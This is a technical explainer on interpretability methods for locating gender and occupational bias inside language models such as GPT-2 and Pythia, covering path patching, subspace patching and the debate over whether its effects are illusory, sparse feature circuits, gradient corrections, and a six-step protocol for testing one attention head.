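The researcher can narrow this further by changing only the input that sets the receiving head's attention, or only the input that the head copies. In GPT-2's name task, four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name. This signal directs the name movers' attention to the other name, which they copy. Ablating one of the four heads could show that it matters to the task, but not that it works by directing the name movers' attention.

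Path patching also separates effects that a total effect would combine. For example, a head may directly make the stereotyped answer less likely but indirectly make it more likely through a later head.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 keeps backup heads between the sender and the receiver from compensating. Components after the receiver can still compensate in step 3, and a backup that is dormant in the intact model goes undetected. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with depth, so researchers must choose which to test. A clear effect along one route shows only that a signal passes through it, and that signal could be about gender or about which person the sentence mentioned first.

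### Swapping one direction inside a component

A head or layer usually does several things, so a researcher may want to swap only the part that represents gender. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 in the component's activation space. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along $v$, the researcher changes B's activation to

$$\text{act}_B + (v \cdot \text{act}_A - v \cdot \text{act}_B)\,v$$

This replaces B's value along $v$ with A's and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. Researchers often find $v$ by training it to produce the desired change in the model's answers, a method called distributed alignment search (DAS).

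Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work through a pathway the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs

$$0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

The first hidden value varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the same output the network gives for an input of 5, although the patch didn't change $h_3$. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from $h_1$ and added part of it to $h_2$.

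An MLP layer has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP compresses 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction carrying the position signal in the name task, both in the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the task, and in the residual stream just after it. This table shows how much the right name's lead over the wrong one fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

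| What they swapped | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the MLP, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

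Removing the part of the MLP direction that could not have influenced the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation did nothing useful. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. It also closely matched the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive, and the earlier heads wrote to it.

The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel, and that the patch changed only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because near-perfect cancellation seems an odd thing for many layers to learn. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the effect can't depend on what the layer learned.

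They found the same pattern when they patched facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They also showed that a popular method of editing facts in a layer's weights is often nearly equivalent to changing one direction in that layer's activations. This would explain why such edits can succeed in layers that do not store the fact. By the same reasoning, a successful bias repair is weak evidence that the bias was in the part researchers changed.

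### The reply to Makelov

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to calling the effect an illusion. They argue that activations vary with the inputs, and that there is no reason to expect this variation to occur only in directions that affect later computation. A faithful direction can therefore have an inactive part too.

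To show this, they apply the test to $h_3$, the value that actually carries the input in the small network. Its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, which splits into $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which the output weights cancel, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which affects the output. Patching from 5 into 1 along the whole direction gives 5. Patching along the second part alone gives 1.8, a fifth of the change, so the test seems to reject the correct answer.

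However, this result depends on leaving the second part at its original length, which is less than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again, so the test accepts $h_3$. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in this example, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the discrepancy larger. The example doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either, because the rescaled test also accepts their illusory direction. The toy network has only one output, so all directions have the same useful part, and the network can't show whether the test detects the problem it illustrates.

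The other objection concerns GPT-2. The MLP patch flipped at most 4.2% of answers, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any structure, and they report success rates of around 85% in their own work with DAS. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that counting flipped answers is too strict a measure, because several components contribute to each answer and a component is important if patching it alone halves the correct answer's lead.

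The two groups disagree more about what to call the patch's effect than about what the effect is. A pathway that an ordinary prompt never activates can't explain why the model gives a biased answer to that prompt, though it may still be useful for controlling the answer. Researchers who use DAS to study a bias should therefore also swap the whole component and repeat the search with random weights.

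Attention heads are less prone to this problem. A head in GPT-2 small expands 64 numbers into 768, so its output weights don't have to discard any direction of their input, as an MLP's must. Later components may still not use what the head writes.

### Sparse feature circuits and a biased classifier

Instead of training one direction for a particular purpose, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, start from features that a sparse autoencoder has already learned. The autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as

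$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is whatever the features fail to capture. The procedure has four steps:

1. Decompose the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs, and the residual stream, into features and errors.
2. Estimate how much the measure of interest would change if each feature took its value from a contrasting prompt, or zero if there is no such prompt. Averaging gradients at ten points between the two values makes the estimate more accurate.
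3. Keep the features whose effects are large in either direction, and do the same for the connections between them.
4. Have a person interpret the remaining features from the texts that activate them and the words that they promote.

For the social-bias test, Marks and colleagues trained classifiers on top of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could classify them all correctly by relying on gender. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

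The circuits contained 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. These included features that promote words associated with women in women's biographies. They judged the features without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means no relation. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

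| Model | Version of the classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia | Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Pythia | Chosen features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia | Chosen features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma | Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma | Random features removed | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
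| Gemma | Chosen features removed | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma | Chosen features removed, then retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

Removing the chosen features almost eliminated the reliance on gender and made the classifiers more accurate. After retraining, they did about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data with the correct labels (93.0% and 95.0%). Removing 55 random features is a weak control, since few of an autoencoder's features are active on any given text and removing so few at random would rarely matter. A comparison with neurons is more informative. Even when Marks and colleagues used gender labels to pick the worst neurons, removing them left Pythia's answers matching gender 73.2% of the time and made Gemma slightly worse.

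The retraining is also a good test for redundancy because it used the same skewed biographies, in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. If other features had carried gender just as clearly, the classifiers could have learned to use those instead, but their predictions still matched gender only about 50% of the time. Information about the profession itself was an equally good guide to the correct answer in those biographies, so some gender information may remain unused.

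This is among the best evidence that researchers can find and remove the internal signals behind a social bias, but it is about features, not heads. The autoencoders break down the output of a whole attention layer, so a feature found there may come from several heads. Marks and colleagues also created the bias themselves with skewed training data. A stereotype that a model learns from billions of words may be spread over many more features, and some of it may be in the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

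### Correcting gradients for self-repair

Gradients can rank thousands of connections quickly, but they underestimate the importance of any component whose removal the model would compensate for. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* introduces a partial remedy called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which works like edge attribution patching but changes how the gradient passes back through the model.

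The main change deals with self-repair inside a single head. Suppose a head reads "The nurse sat down. The nurse said that" and attends equally to both mentions of the nurse. If a researcher lowers its attention score for one mention, softmax shifts the weight to the other, which holds the same information, and the output hardly changes. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ how much the answer's score would rise if that weight rose. The gradient for the attention score $a_j$ is then

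$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Suppose the two mentions each have a weight of 0.49 and $g = 1$, and a third token has a weight of 0.02 and $g = 0$. The gradient for either mention is then $0.49 \times 0.02$, or about 0.01, so an earlier head that helps this one find the nurse would seem almost useless.

GIM makes three corrections:

- It recalculates the attention weights at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which flattens them. At a temperature of 2, the weights in the example become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the gradient is about four times as large, apart from a constant factor.
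- It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as fixed.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If $X = 3$, the product $4X \times 5X$ is 180, but multiplying $X$ by the ordinary gradient gives 360.

On a benchmark of name, arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks in four models, circuits found with GIM scored an average of 2.13. The best other method with a complete set of results scored 1.56, ordinary edge attribution patching 0.93 and random selection 0.27. The score measures how much of the model's performance the circuits retain, so a score above 1 means they favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Leaving out opposing components would have that effect. On a second measure, which measures how closely circuits match the full model, GIM did about as well as the best other method. The second measure is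 more relevant to bias, because a circuit without the opposing heads would look more biased than the model is.

The attention correction may not be the most helpful of the three. In a related test of which input words affected the model's output, removing it usually changed the results much less than removing either of the other two. The attention correction also assumes that any change to the model would affect all the interacting attention scores together, an assumption the paper calls naive. None of the three corrections targets backup heads or neurons that oppose a head, and none of the experiments measured social bias. GIM is therefore best used to choose which heads to test by patching.

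### What each method can support

| Method | Claim it can support | With self-repair | With opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a clean run | The answer depends on what this head does differently on the two prompts | Understates the effect, or misses it if another head takes over | Understates the effect if later components cancel part of the signal |
| Restoring a corrupted run | The head's signal is enough to bring back the preference | Finds active duplicates but not dormant backups | Understates the effect in the same way |
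| Path patching | The signal reaches the answer by this route | Blocks repair before the receiver, not after it | Separates helpful routes from opposing ones |
| Swapping a direction | This direction can control the answer | Later components can still compensate | Can upset a normal balance and make an inactive component look important |
| Sparse feature circuits | The answer depends on these interpretable features | Can miss features that duplicate each other | Keeps features of both signs, but the error terms may hide some opposition |
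| GIM | These connections are good candidates | Corrects for attention and normalisation only | Keeps the sign, but later cancellation still lowers the score |

### Four kinds of evidence about one head

Most of these methods test whether a head or direction affects the answer, but showing what a head's signal means takes further evidence. Quirke arranges the usual tests as a ladder: necessity, readability, repair in the same prompt, and transfer to another prompt. In his clearest case, five clock-time heads in Qwen2.5-7B passed the first three tests but failed the fourth.

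Ablating all five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. Restoring them while the model read the question repaired 72% of this damage. When only the leading head was ablated, restoring it while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage, but restoring it during the answer repaired only 6%. These results suggested that the head held the instruction to add or subtract times. The transfer test did not support this, since the effect was 1.209, compared with 1.338 for the same-operation control.

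Two heads that Llama 3 uses to compare numbers showed a similar pattern. They repaired 95% and 104% of the damage in the same prompt, but moving their outputs to the opposite question changed the source answer's log-probability by −0.21 and −0.02. Quirke tested arithmetic and similar tasks, not bias, and ran the full transfer test on only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task.

A failed transfer is hard to interpret if the method can't detect successful ones. Quirke checked this with a vector known to carry a task in Qwen. Adding it to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but adding it to a prompt that explicitly specified the opposite task never changed the answer. A bias experiment should therefore transfer a head's output into a sentence that doesn't determine the pronoun, since the method has at least been shown to work on that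 kind of prompt.

A head can also fail an early test and pass a later one. For example, a head with a duplicate can fail the test of necessity and still carry the information, so failing that test shouldn't end the investigation.

### Testing one claim from start to finish

Vig and colleagues found that head 10 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small gives most of its attention to the stereotypical candidate when the model reads a pronoun. Before claiming that this head carries a gender stereotype in pronoun resolution, a researcher needs to check the attention pattern on new sentences. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that an earlier study had labelled a "previous-token head", and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts.

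The researcher also needs a score that isolates the stereotype. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", let the margin be the log-probability of "was caring" minus that of "was screaming", and let $D$ be the margin with "she" minus the margin with "he". A positive $D$ could mean that the model links "she" with the nurse, or just that it links "she" with caring. Exchanging the nurse and the farmer reverses the first link but not the second, so the score is

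$$S = \frac{D_{\text{nurse first}} - D_{\text{farmer first}}}{2}$$

If $D$ is 0.5 with the nurse first and −0.9 with the farmer first, then $S$ is 0.7, and the remaining −0.2 is unrelated to the occupations.

The order below goes from the model's behaviour to the meaning of the head's signal. The researcher should use different occupations to choose the head and to test it.

| Step | Experiment | Result that counts against the claim | Strongest wording if the head passes |
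|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure $S$ for many pairs of occupations | $S$ is near zero, or large for only a few pairs | "GPT-2 small tends to resolve these pronouns stereotypically." |
| 2 | Patch the head in both directions between stereotyped and neutral occupations | It affects $S$ no more than random heads do, even when likely backups are also removed | "This head affects the stereotyped reading." |
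| 3 | Ablate the head, then restore its output at one word at a time | Restoring it at the pronoun or later repairs nothing | "The head's effect depends on its output at these words." |
| 4 | Patch the routes from the head to later heads and to the output | On balance, the routes lower $S$ | "The head promotes the stereotyped reading through these routes." |
| 5 | Replace the occupations with "the woman" and "the man" | The head accounts for as large a share of $S$ as before | "The head matters more for stereotyped readings than for ordinary gender." |
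| 6 | Move the head's output to a new sentence with an open pronoun | Control sentences have the same effect | "On these sentences, the head carries a link between occupation and gender." |

A head that fails step 2 may still have a duplicate, so the step includes removing likely backups. In step 5, the researcher should compare shares of $S$ rather than absolute effects, because $S$ will probably be much larger for "the woman" and "the man". If the head accounts for a fifth of $S$ in both cases, it probably helps the model resolve gendered pronouns in general. A stereotype may have its effect through this head, but the head isn't specific to stereotypes.

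Step 6 needs the most careful design. In the name task, the main signal between heads was about position, so this head may only be marking the first or second person in the sentence. It could also be passing on the gender of the pronoun, with other components applying the stereotype. To separate these possibilities, the researcher could take the head's output at "she" from three different sentences and insert it at "they" in "The carpenter examined the secretary for injuries because they", with "were" in the continuations. The table shows which person the model should then favour more than before:

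| What the head carries | From "The nurse examined the farmer… she" | From "The farmer examined the nurse… she" | From "The guest examined the host… she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position of the chosen person | Carpenter | Secretary | Neither |
| The gender of the pronoun | Secretary | Secretary | Secretary |
| A link to a job associated with women | Secretary | Secretary | Neither |

Only the last row supports the claim. The researcher should first confirm that the model has no strong preference in the guest sentence and that it doesn't read "they" as referring to both people.

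Even a head that passes all six steps may not be where the bias comes from. An earlier layer could have linked "nurse" with women before the word's representation reached this head. To check, the researcher could run the nurse sentence but replace the head's input from "nurse" with the input it would have received from a neutral occupation, leaving the rest unchanged. If the stereotyped signal disappears, the head was using an association formed in earlier layers, so it is accurate to say that the head passes the stereotype on.
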